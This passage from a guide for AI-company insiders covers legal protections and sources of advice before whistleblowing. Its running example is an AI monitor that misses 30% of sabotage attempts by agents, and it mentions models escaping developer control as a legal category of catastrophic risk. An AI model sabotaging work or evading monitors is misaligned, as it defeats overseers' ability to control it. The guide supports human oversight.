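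In the example, a concern judged "not worrying" still has a 7% chance of being serious, which can be enough to act on. If staying silent about a real danger would be 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, it makes sense to raise any concern with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being serious. A false alarm does much less harm if the insider only asks a colleague or a manager, so a small remaining doubt can justify doing that even when it doesn't justify going outside the company. An insider who is still worried can take the matter to a lawyer. If the lawyer wants technical advice, it should come from new experts, because the original ones might repeat any mistake they made.

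## What the law protects before a report is made

An insider who talks to someone outside the company runs several legal risks. The employer may sue the insider for sharing information, a court may order the adviser to disclose the conversation, and the insider may lose their job. Different laws cover these risks, so an insider who is protected against one is often still exposed to the others.

Whistleblower laws mainly protect an insider's job. They usually list who the insider may report to, such as officials, managers and sometimes lawyers. The list rarely includes independent experts who could help the insider decide whether there is anything to report. In the United States, an insider who asks such an expert first is therefore often less protected than one who reports immediately. European and British law offers somewhat more protection.

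The law matters little if a question is careful enough. Nora's third draft contains no facts about her employer, so the company has little to sue over and there is no disclosure for whistleblower law to protect. The law becomes important when she wants to tell an adviser what happened.

### The American immunity for trade secrets

Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison. But a conviction requires that the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. An insider who wants to know whether a monitor is reliable enough would hardly fit this description, so a civil lawsuit is the more realistic danger.

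Since May 2016, a whistleblower exception, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has protected individuals from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney. They must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A separate clause protects disclosures in court documents filed under seal.

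The word "investigating" suggests that insiders needn't have decided to report anything, and "suspected" suggests that they needn't be right. Nora could therefore tell a lawyer about the shortened reasoning and ask whether the company is breaking a law.

She couldn't safely tell a researcher the same thing, because a researcher is neither an official nor an attorney. The immunity allows a secret to reach an official "indirectly", so an insider might argue that the researcher was only passing the secret on. But Nora wants the researcher's opinion, and she hasn't decided to contact an official.

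Because of the purpose requirement, the immunity may not cover even a conversation with Nora's lawyer if she thinks the monitor is dangerous but doesn't suspect that anyone has broken a law. This gap has probably narrowed because some of the companies' safety promises are now legally binding. In California, for example, a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published safety framework. Nora could ask a lawyer whether the poor monitoring violates that framework. She should discuss only that question, because "solely" probably excludes a conversation that also helps prepare a newspaper story.

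#### What the immunity leaves out

The immunity applies to trade-secret law and doesn't mention lawsuits for breach of contract. A court may refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who consulted a lawyer about a possible crime, but section 1833(b) doesn't guarantee this. Section 1833(b) may therefore give less protection to an insider who reveals a decision to shorten safety testing, which may be confidential but not a trade secret, than to one who reveals a valuable training method.

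The immunity in Section 1833(b) also doesn't prevent an employer from suing. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee relied on the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at that stage because it wasn't yet clear what the documents contained or what the employee planned to do with them. The immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access to files either. Nora would be safer describing what she knows from her own work than copying test results for her lawyer.

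Any agreement about confidential information that an employer has signed or updated with an employee since May 2016 must mention the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations. Contractors and consultants count as employees for this rule. An employer that omits the notice can't recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment) or legal fees from that person. Insiders can check their own contracts for the notice without asking anyone.

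### Legal privilege before hiring a lawyer

Privilege determines whether anyone can demand the insider's conversation with a lawyer as evidence. The immunity covers the separate question of whether the insider was allowed to share the information. In the United States, privilege protects what the client and the lawyer said to each other but not the facts themselves, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The company's lawyers couldn't make Nora repeat what she told her own lawyer, but they could ask her under oath how many sabotage attempts the monitor had missed.

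People who haven't hired a lawyer yet can have this protection too. California's Evidence Code defines a client as anyone who consults a lawyer to hire one or get legal advice. The American Bar Association's model rules also require lawyers to keep the secrets of prospective clients, even if they never take the case. But the comments to those rules exclude people who send a lawyer information without reason to expect that the lawyer is willing to discuss it. It is therefore safer for an insider to ask for a confidential consultation first and share the details after the lawyer has agreed.

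Privilege is easy to lose. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Co.* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer weren't privileged because she sent them from a work computer after the company had warned staff that it might read their messages. An employee can also lose privilege by repeating the lawyer's advice to a friend. A company's in-house lawyer works for the company, so the company decides whether to reveal what an employee tells that lawyer.

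A law degree alone doesn't make an adviser's answer privileged. If one of the experts AIWI recruits for Nora's question is a lawyer, Nora would still have difficulty claiming privilege for the answer, since AIWI's staff would have read everything and the lawyer might never have agreed to advise her as a client. If she wants privilege, she should have her own lawyer.

### Experts who help the lawyer

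American courts have a partial solution for insiders who doubt that a lawyer would understand their problem. It is named after Louis Kovel, an accountant at a tax law firm. Kovel refused to tell a grand jury what one of the firm's clients had said to him, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt.

An appeals court overturned the sentence in *United States v. Kovel* (1961), comparing the accountant to an interpreter. An interpreter's presence doesn't end the privilege when a client speaks only a foreign language, and the court reasoned that accounting can be just as foreign to a lawyer. The conversation is privileged only if the client is seeking the lawyer's advice rather than the accountant's.

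Many courts have applied this reasoning to other kinds of experts, but some interpret it narrowly. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), the same appeals court considered conversations in which a company's tax lawyer had questioned an investment banker about a planned deal. The court held that the conversations weren't privileged, even though they had helped the lawyer advise the company, because the banker had supplied new information instead of explaining what the client had said.

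The order of events would matter for Nora. She would first consult a lawyer about whether her company had misled the public about its monitoring. The lawyer would then engage a researcher, preferably in writing, to explain the test results and report to the lawyer. Communications under this arrangement would have a reasonable chance of being privileged. The chance would be much smaller if Nora asked the researcher whether she should be worried and only then hired a lawyer. Even if she consulted the lawyer first, *Ackert* leaves a risk that privilege would not apply if the researcher added facts about how other companies monitor their agents.

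Advice from Third Opinion is normally unprotected, because the insider wants the expert's own opinion and no lawyer has asked for it. A lawyer can submit a question to the service for a client, which is closer to Kovel's situation. But AIWI's staff and the experts would not be working under the lawyer's direction in the usual sense, so a court might well treat their answers as ordinary outside advice.

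Extending privilege to the expert also doesn't settle whether the lawyer may reveal a trade secret to them. Section 1833(b) mentions attorneys but not the people they hire. A court might treat the expert as part of the lawyer's team, but a cautious lawyer would share only what the expert needs for the explanation. Nora's second draft revealed too much for an anonymous expert, but it might be suitable for this one if they have signed a confidentiality agreement.

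### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has applied to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" and have additional duties. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI also passed the revenue threshold. Other companies have probably joined them since.

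The protection depends on what the insider reports:

- Any employee may report a suspected violation of law, including SB 53 itself. Under California's older whistleblower law, the report can go to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.
- Only "covered employees" may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. They are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. FindLaw's copy of the statute lists the permitted recipients as California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to deal with the issue.

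A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The insider needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is specific and substantial.

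Nora tests monitors, so she is very likely a covered employee, and an agent that escapes its developer's control is on the list. But she would need good reason to think the poor monitoring could contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An expert could help her work this out, but SB 53 doesn't protect her if she asks one. LawAI worries that the threshold will discourage reports because the harm from new AI risks is hard to estimate. It contrasts the rule with New York's, which can cover a danger to even one person.

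Tom might have an easier time. SB 53 requires developers to publish reports about the risks of new models. If Omega leaves out something the law requires, any employee may report the omission without estimating casualties. For such concerns, a lawyer may be more useful than a technical expert.

#### Internal questions that count as reports

Managers are on both lists, so a worried question to a manager may be a protected disclosure if it contains enough information. This is probably the closest SB 53 comes to protecting requests for advice. It helps insiders who trust their managers, but a colleague without authority to investigate isn't on the list, even if they know more about the problem.

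Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but to be protected from retaliation they need reasonable cause for that belief, which is a higher standard. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this rule if the company identified them and retaliated. The insiders who most need advice are likely to be in this position.

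California's protections don't clearly cover contractors, even though many outside testers work under contract. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure. The labor commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, but employees can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced by Republican senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties, would protect more people by covering current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal an advanced model, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number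 of casualties.

The bill has not become law. It went to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025, the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us, on its page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed this as the latest action in June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

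As of early December, neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment appears to have become law. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of amendments to the defence bill as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that senators had filed them but the Senate hadn't taken them up. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill.

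Neither the bill nor the amendment would do much for an insider who only wants advice. The bill protects people who give information to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. It doesn't mention lawyers or outside experts, and the amendment presumably has the same gap, since its protections are nearly identical. Bullock and Arnold (2025) noted in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the bill wouldn't protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups either.

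Bullock and Arnold consider this limit sensible. If the law protected disclosures to anyone, a resentful employee could hand technical secrets to a competitor without punishment. This is a good reason not to protect every conversation, but Congress could address the risk with a narrower rule. For example, it could protect confidential questions to an expert with no ties to a competitor, provided the insider reveals no more than the expert needs to answer.

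The bill might even increase the need for advice. Insiders wouldn't have to prove that a danger was real, but they would need a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond to it appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to delete the part about the company's response (*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, 2026). They argue that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts would take years to settle its meaning, and a company could defend itself by pointing to any superficial measure. Under the current wording, Nora would have to judge both how dangerous the monitor's failures were and whether the company had responded appropriately.

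Gitau and colleagues also propose to protect employees who help each other make a disclosure, and outside evaluators who have access to a company's systems under a written agreement. They would forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements that discourage protected reports, since many people stay silent because of terms that a court might not enforce. AIWI's founder co-wrote the analysis, which describes Third Opinion, but none of its amendments would protect an insider for consulting an outside expert.

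### The European Union

Article 20 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to ensure that comprehensive, independent information and advice is free and easily accessible to the public. The right to this advice covers employees, contractors, the self-employed, volunteers and others who learn of a breach through their work.

But the advice covers procedures, legal remedies, protection against retaliation and the rights of the people accused. An adviser could tell Nora which authority handles reports about AI and what would happen to her job. Article 20 is the most generous rule on advice, but it doesn't require anyone to tell her whether a 30% miss rate is dangerous, which is the kind of question Third Opinion tries to answer.

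The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of the act, with effect from 2 August 2026. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers to the public, so an insider who reports a neglected risk may be reporting a breach of law. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about potential breaches, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly violating its wording. It therefore protects more uncertain insiders than a law that requires an established offence, but they still need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true.

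The directive protects people who report internally, report to an authority or, under certain conditions, make information public. Asking three experts a confidential question is none of these. The directive also protects "facilitators", people who confidentially help someone with a report in a work-related context. A colleague who helps Nora write her report may qualify, but an expert who answers an anonymous question before she has decided to report anything probably doesn't. Even if the expert did qualify, the protection would cover the expert and not Nora.

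These rights take effect through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in Paris can rely on them more easily than one in San Francisco, even if both send a report to Brussels about the same model.

#### The exception for revealing wrongdoing

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive comes closer to protecting a conversation with an expert. Under Article 5, a court must reject a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. Unlike the American immunity, this exception has no list of permitted recipients, and "misconduct" covers more than violations of law.

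An insider could argue that telling an expert in confidence was the most careful way to reveal possible misconduct. The employer could answer that she hadn't revealed any misconduct, since she didn't know whether there was any. The directive's introductory text leaves room for the exception to cover people who had every reason to believe in good faith that they met its conditions, but someone who asks an expert because she is unsure may not meet that standard. The exception is therefore a possible defence in court, but it would be risky to rely on it in advance.

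Article 5 also allows workers to disclose a trade secret to their representatives, such as members of a works council, if the representatives need the information to do their job. This is a rare case in which EU law protects a confidential conversation with someone who isn't a lawyer, an official or a manager. However, few works councils will include an expert on AI monitoring, and public safety may fall outside their duties.

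### The United Kingdom

British law protects workers who seek legal advice more directly than American law does. Under section 43D of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a qualifying disclosure is protected if a worker makes it in the course of obtaining legal advice. Dismissing the worker because of that disclosure is automatically unfair. When talking to a lawyer, a Google DeepMind employee in London could therefore have protection that an employee in California might lack.

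The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as that somebody's health or safety is in danger or is likely to be. This danger can be to a single person, and it counts even if no one has broken a law. The act also cancels any part of a confidentiality agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure.

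Disclosures to other outsiders, including technical experts, must meet stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. Usually, the worker must also have told the employer or a regulator first, or have reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. It must also be reasonable in all the circumstances to tell this particular recipient. There is a separate route for exceptionally serious failures.

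A British court could conceivably protect an insider who consulted a confidential expert, because an expert might be a more reasonable recipient than a newspaper. But the insider would have to prove, after losing the job, that the disclosure qualified for protection, and people seeking a first opinion often have not raised the matter with anyone yet.

The disclosure must also contain information. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal required enough specific facts to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. Nora's third draft would almost certainly fail this test. This doesn't hurt her if the company never learns about her question. But if the company finds out and fires her for asking, having left out details to protect its secrets could weaken her claim to whistleblower protection.

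### Whether AIWI's host can refuse to hand over records

Because AIWI's host is a German association, German law largely determines what a court could demand from it. In criminal cases, only members of certain professions may refuse to testify about what people told them in confidence. The list in Section 53 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure includes lawyers, doctors, clergy, journalists and several kinds of counsellors, but not whistleblower advisers. Protection against the seizure of documents largely follows the same list, so the police could probably take the association's records with the proper authority.

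AIWI could try to rely on the rule for journalists, but that rule covers people who help produce news or similar published content, and AIWI passes on private questions without publishing them. It also isn't an official reporting office, which would have special confidentiality duties under Germany's whistleblower act. A lawyer who works with AIWI could refuse to testify about their own clients, but this wouldn't cover everything in AIWI's files.

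Civil cases are more promising for AIWI. Under section 383 of the Code of Civil Procedure, people may refuse to testify about matters entrusted to them because of their profession, if the nature of those matters requires secrecy. Advisers to whistleblowers can reasonably argue that this includes them, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept the argument for a small non-profit. People who may refuse to testify generally don't have to produce documents on the same subject either.

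To get a German court's help obtaining documents for a lawsuit in the United States, an American company would also have to use an international procedure, which Germany allows only under narrow conditions. The company would have to describe the documents precisely, which is hard if it doesn't know what questions AIWI has received. It might find it easier to demand the insider's own copy, or to question an expert who lives in the United States.

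AIWI is therefore right to warn about court orders, and its early deletion of conversations probably protects insiders more reliably than a legal right to refuse disclosure.

### Losing the job over a lawful conversation

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. It doesn't need to show that the employee broke a contract or revealed a secret. If a company learned that Nora had sent an outside expert a question that contained no confidential information, it could still decide that it no longer trusted her and dismiss her.

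The law may not protect American employees from being fired for consulting a lawyer. In *Chapman v. Adia Services* (1997), an Ohio appeals court allowed an employee to sue after being fired for doing so. In *Porterfield v. Mascari II* (2003), Maryland's highest court ruled against an employee who was fired after saying she wanted legal advice before responding to a poor evaluation. Attorney-client privilege did not protect either employee from dismissal, because it only keeps conversations with a lawyer out of evidence.

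Insiders who later make a protected report have a better position. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, warns companies that people fired after raising concerns about weak AI safeguards may sue under California or New York law. But an earlier conversation with an expert can complicate such a case. Under California law, an employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for a legitimate reason. A private consultation that broke company rules could provide that reason. The federal bill would use the same two-step test.

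If any of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had made a protected report beforehand, a court would have had to decide whether OpenAI fired that researcher for the report or for how they handled information. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to create a presumption of retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity. This would help insiders who report soon after getting advice, but the employer could still rebut it by pointing to the consultation.

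The loss can go well beyond a salary. According to Gitau and colleagues, engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. That would be roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in shares or similar rights. American courts haven't settled whether a whistleblower can recover shares that haven't vested. Employees on work visas may also lose the right to stay in the country. An insider in this position has good reason to consult a lawyer first, even if an expert could answer the technical question sooner.

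### Advisers compared

The table assumes that the insider works in the United States unless it mentions another country. "Immunity" means the trade-secret immunity in section 1833(b).

| Adviser | What the insider may share | What protection applies |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Public information and general questions, unless the employer allows more | No privilege or immunity. A colleague with authority to act may count as a recipient of an internal report. |
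| Anonymous expert | A threshold question without confidential information | Anonymity and the expert's promise of secrecy, but no privilege or immunity. UK law may protect a disclosure under strict conditions. |
| The insider's own lawyer | The facts, including trade secrets if the purpose is to investigate a suspected violation of law. Other confidential details may lead to a contract dispute. | Privilege, even before hiring the lawyer, and immunity for trade secrets. UK law also protects the job. |
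| Expert working under the lawyer | What the lawyer needs explained, with trade secrets left out where possible | Probably privilege under the Kovel doctrine. It is unclear whether the immunity extends to the expert. |
| Regulator | Facts about a suspected violation, or about a danger that the applicable law covers | Immunity if the insider suspects a violation, and protection from retaliation for those whom the law covers. No privilege. |

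## Other sources of early advice and the handover to a lawyer

Third Opinion usually takes weeks and can't accept the confidential facts of a case, so some insiders may be better off asking someone else. A compliance officer can look up how the company's AI monitor performs but works for the company. A whistleblower lawyer works for the insider but may know very little about AI monitors.

| Whom to ask | What they know best | What an insider can share | Time to an answer | Whose interest they serve |
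|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Opinion | The technical subject | A general question | Weeks | The insider's, and the public's as AIWI sees it |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | AI companies' safety policies and promises | A general question | One call | The insider's, and AI safety as he sees it |
| Lawyer at a support organisation | Whistleblower law | The facts, within the limits of trade-secret law | No fixed time, but faster in urgent cases | The client's |
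| The company's own channel | The company's systems and plans | Nearly everything | Up to 30 days for a first update on misconduct at OpenAI | The company's |
| AI chatbot | Published information | Nothing confidential, if a company hosts it | Seconds | Depends on how its developer trained it |

### Zach Stein-Perlman's calls with employees

Through his project AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman tracked what frontier AI companies were doing about safety and said what he thought they should do. In 2024 he began offering confidential calls to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Meta AI. People who had or expected a job offer from one of these companies could also book a call, and he invited anyone else who was interested to ask.

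He offered to answer questions about the companies' current safety practices, policies, commitments and public statements. He thought companies have an incentive to mislead even their own staff, and that most employees are too busy to check. He could probably have told Tom in a single call which labs published their evals. Nora's question about how reliable a monitor should be was further from his speciality.

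He offered to put insiders who knew of wrongdoing in touch with former employees who could advise them confidentially, employment lawyers he had vetted, and communications professionals who could help them deal with the media.

One reader of the announcement asked Stein-Perlman for strong evidence that he could keep a secret, because callers would be risking a lot. He replied that he couldn't really provide any, and that he wished he had a proper system for anonymous communication. Another reader trusted him but didn't think he had much experience with confidential information. Stein-Perlman pointed out that potential whistleblowers didn't have to go through him, since the journalist Kelsey Piper and one or two former OpenAI employees were publicly willing to talk to them. He thought questions about safety policy were much less risky, since talking to outsiders about safety was presumably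 normal. After OpenAI's dismissals in 2026, its employees can't safely assume that such conversations are normal.

It isn't clear whether the service still exists. Stein-Perlman promised it for "at least the next month" and didn't know whether he would continue. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory entry for his newsletter, lists no issue after September 2025. He doesn't seem to have announced an end to the calls, but an insider shouldn't count on getting a call.

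### Lawyers who advise undecided insiders

AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide last updated in November 2025, recommends Psst, The Signals Network, and LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) to AI insiders. All three offer free, privileged advice before any disclosure, and insiders can stay anonymous in the first consultation.

According to AIWI, insiders don't have to be certain before they contact such an organisation, though many think they do. Most of these organisations help people who don't yet know whether anyone has broken a law, and none will require a disclosure. They mainly want to know whether the public has an interest in the matter. Psst says it has significant experience with concerns about conduct that may be perfectly legal, and it puts almost everything in AI in this category.

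The Government Accountability Project, which has defended whistleblowers for over 40 years, also takes cases from people who are still deciding whether to come forward. It charges greatly reduced rates and handles some cases for free. It has worked mainly on misconduct in government and business, so it would suit an engineer who suspects fraud in a government contract better than one with doubts about a training method.

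These lawyers can tell Nora what she may say and to whom. But AIWI acknowledges that most of the organisations have no AI experts on staff, so they would need outside help to judge whether a 30% miss rate is dangerous.

#### What to put in the first message

Insiders should check each organisation's instructions on what to send, because they differ. AIWI's *LASST* asks for a very high-level description and nothing that might breach a duty of confidentiality to an employer. AIWI's *Psst.org* asks for details of the concern, but no documents. Psst encrypts its request form, and only its legal team can read what insiders send.

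LASST's approach is safer for a first message because the insider can find out whether the lawyer is willing to help before revealing anything. Insiders can do the same with Psst by describing the problem in general terms and saving the details for the consultation. Both organisations say they speed up urgent cases, but neither promises an answer within a set time.

An insider should also check that the organisation is still taking cases. Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology projects, has marked LASST's fund as inactive since April 2026 in its entry *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*. The directory may be wrong, but its inactive marking is more recent than AIWI's recommendation.

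#### Waiting for a second insider

Psst, unusually, lets people who can't decide leave an account of their concern in its encrypted "Safe" and wait. If somebody else deposits a similar concern, Psst's lawyers contact both people and ask whether they would like advice on acting together. Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reported that staff at Psst, which then had five employees, compared the deposits themselves but were developing an algorithm to do it.

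This could help an insider who has seen only one piece of a project, since a second person may have seen another. A match also makes it less likely that the insider misunderstood something, though two colleagues can share a misunderstanding. If no match comes, the insider learns almost nothing, because perhaps nobody else was worried or had heard of Psst. Someone with an urgent concern should therefore ask for a lawyer immediately, which Psst's form also allows.

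### The company's own channel

Colleagues who handle concerns inside the company can look at the test results, and they may know that another team is already fixing the problem. The insider doesn't have to disguise trade secrets when talking with them.

#### Asking for advice at OpenAI

In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) tells staff who aren't sure whether something counts as misconduct to "tell us anyway". It prefers that staff raise AI safety concerns in ordinary work discussions first, because judging such concerns can require a lot of context. If they are uncomfortable with this or think an issue needs more attention, they can go to the Compliance team. They can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting system that Compliance manages.

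OpenAI doesn't offer advice separately from reporting. It refers questions about the policy to Compliance, which also reviews reports, and it expects managers to pass concerns on promptly through the reporting channels. An employee who only wants a manager's opinion may accidentally start a formal process. Some universities and companies employ an ombuds, a neutral adviser whom staff can consult off the record, and OpenAI could do the same.

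Compliance reads the concern, discusses it with specialists, and can then pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. It aims to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If Nora worked at OpenAI, she might learn that the release lead had seen her results and had the authority to accept them, but she still wouldn't know whether it was dangerous for the monitor to miss 30% of sabotage attempts.

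OpenAI aims to reply to reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For AI safety concerns, it promises only to follow up and tell the employee when the review has ended.

OpenAI says it can't identify anonymous users of the Integrity Line from technical data. But it warns that it may not be able to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague, and a vague safety concern would probably be just as hard to review. Nora's third draft, which she wrote for outside experts, would be nearly useless here. She would have to send something like her first draft, and since she runs the tests, Compliance could easily guess who wrote it.

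#### Asking for advice at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for employees' safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services, an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (its main set of safety rules), and a general forum for sharing concerns and suggesting improvements. The forum is the closest to a source of advice, because employees can use it without accusing anyone of breaking a rule, but colleagues can presumably read what they write there.

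Anthropic published its rules for the anonymous channel in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president instead. Outside research partners and evaluators also seem able to use the channel. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies that it had not published at the time.

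The officer probably understands a technical concern better than a compliance team would. But an insider who doubts how the company applies its safety rules may be doubting the officer's decisions, and might not want the officer to be the first to read the concern.

As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. Their staff may have similar channels, but outsiders couldn't compare them.

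#### Whose side the channel is on

OpenAI's legal team ran its channel for raising concerns when Transformer criticised the channel in 2025. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomes the larger role for Compliance and rates the new policy as the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. But AIWI still can't tell how independent Compliance is from the lawyers and executives. OpenAI doesn't describe a way to appeal, and it promises only staff in the EU that it will ask for their consent before sharing their identity. It also doesn't rule out claiming legal privilege over its discussions of a report, so an employee who later sued for retaliation might be unable to see what the company had said about her concern.

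AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. It cites the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, which warns that company lawyers who receive complaints must act in the company's interest. AIWI also points out that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally.

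That figure is high partly because most people start internally, including about 75% of the commission's award winners in 2021. If both figures described the same group, people who started internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't, since (95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3. But the figures describe different groups, and the award winners all had successful cases. An employer also can't retaliate against someone it can't identify, and people who go straight to a regulator can often hide their names. The difference may therefore be due more to losing anonymity than to using an internal channel.

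AIWI suggests asking whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the problem and whether fixing it would be in their interest. If an overworked team has forgotten to repair a monitor, the company's channel is probably the quickest way to get it fixed. If executives have knowingly accepted the risk to meet a release date, an employee who objects will learn little and become easier to suspect later.

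### Asking an AI chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers in seconds, but it sends the question to an AI developer, which may be the insider's employer or a competitor. Allwork.Space's *Lawyers Warn AI At Work Comes With Legal Risk As Courts Signal* (2026) reports that American lawyers warn such conversations may not stay private in a legal dispute. Similarly, Gowling WLG's *AI and privilege* explains that in the UK a chatbot isn't a lawyer, so its advice isn't privileged by itself.

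A model running on the insider's own computer doesn't send the question anywhere, though company rules may forbid storing confidential facts on that computer. Small local models also tend to contain less information than the best hosted ones. No published study seems to have tested how well either kind can be used to assess AI insiders' concerns. A chatbot may still help explain a law or find published safety standards, as long as the insider checks the answer.

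### Moving from Third Opinion to a lawyer

If Nora is still worried after reading the experts' answers, AIWI can help her find a support organisation with its own lawyers. She can get this help without telling AIWI the facts.

Her conversations with the lawyer are privileged, so she can now explain what happened at work. The lawyer will probably ask for her employer's name early on, to check for conflicts of interest. The lawyer will also ask what she has signed, what the company has promised publicly, who already knows about the problem and what evidence exists. She can use the experts' answers to identify which facts matter, such as whether the company's agents can change important systems without approval.

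The answers themselves don't become privileged when she gives them to the lawyer. If she keeps a copy, the company might be able to demand it in a lawsuit, but if she doesn't, after 21 days AIWI may delete the only version she can reach. She should ask the lawyer whether to keep a copy before she copies or deletes anything, because American courts can punish people who destroy evidence when they expect a lawsuit.

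#### Whether to see the lawyer first

AIWI's advice isn't entirely consistent about whether to consult experts or a lawyer first. Its home page puts the experts first, but its guide to legal funding strongly recommends a lawyer even for people who are "just exploring" their options. The guide also says that a lawyer can bring in technical experts under privilege.

Whether to see a lawyer first depends on the question. Tom could ask about publishing evals without revealing anything confidential, so he had little to gain from attorney-client privilege, and the answers might have spared him a legal consultation. An insider who can't explain the question without revealing a trade secret should see a lawyer first, as should anyone who already expects a conflict with the employer.

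#### How the experts can join

Where the law permits it, AIWI offers to introduce the experts from Third Opinion to the insider's legal organisation. These experts already know the subject, so the lawyer doesn't have to spend weeks looking for an expert. The lawyer should then engage the expert for a new task, so that their later conversations may be privileged under the Kovel doctrine. AIWI would presumably have to release the expert from the promise not to tell anyone about the original question.

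The expert's earlier answer can cause problems in court. Suppose an expert told Nora that missing 30% of sabotage attempts was acceptable if a person approved every important change, then called the situation dangerous after learning from the lawyer that nobody approves the changes. Both opinions are reasonable, but the company's lawyers could quote the first one without its condition. They might also question the expert about the anonymous exchange. If the case may go to court, the lawyer might therefore prefer a new expert and use the original one only to explain the technology.

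#### How to pay for it

Advice from the three organisations in AIWI's guide is free, but a long dispute can be expensive. AIWI estimates that legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000. The organisations decide case by case whether to help and how much to give:

- LASST covers legal costs in the United States, including technical consultants if the legal work needs them. It doesn't require insiders to prove financial need, but it prefers to pay after they have incurred the cost.
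- Psst works internationally and can also pay for living expenses, security and mental health care during a case, though its fund is small.
- The Signals Network covers a similar range of costs internationally but doesn't pay living expenses over the long term.

An insider can combine grants. For example, LASST might pay a lawyer while another fund pays for therapy. Unless time is short, AIWI recommends contacting one organisation first so that fewer people learn about the case. Some lawyers charge nothing at first and take a share of any money the insider wins.

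None of these grants is meant to replace an engineer's salary or shares. At Anthropic, a median engineer's equity for one year is worth more than AIWI's highest estimate of legal fees. An insider should therefore ask the lawyer early what would happen to unvested shares after a dismissal.

#### Coming to a lawyer late

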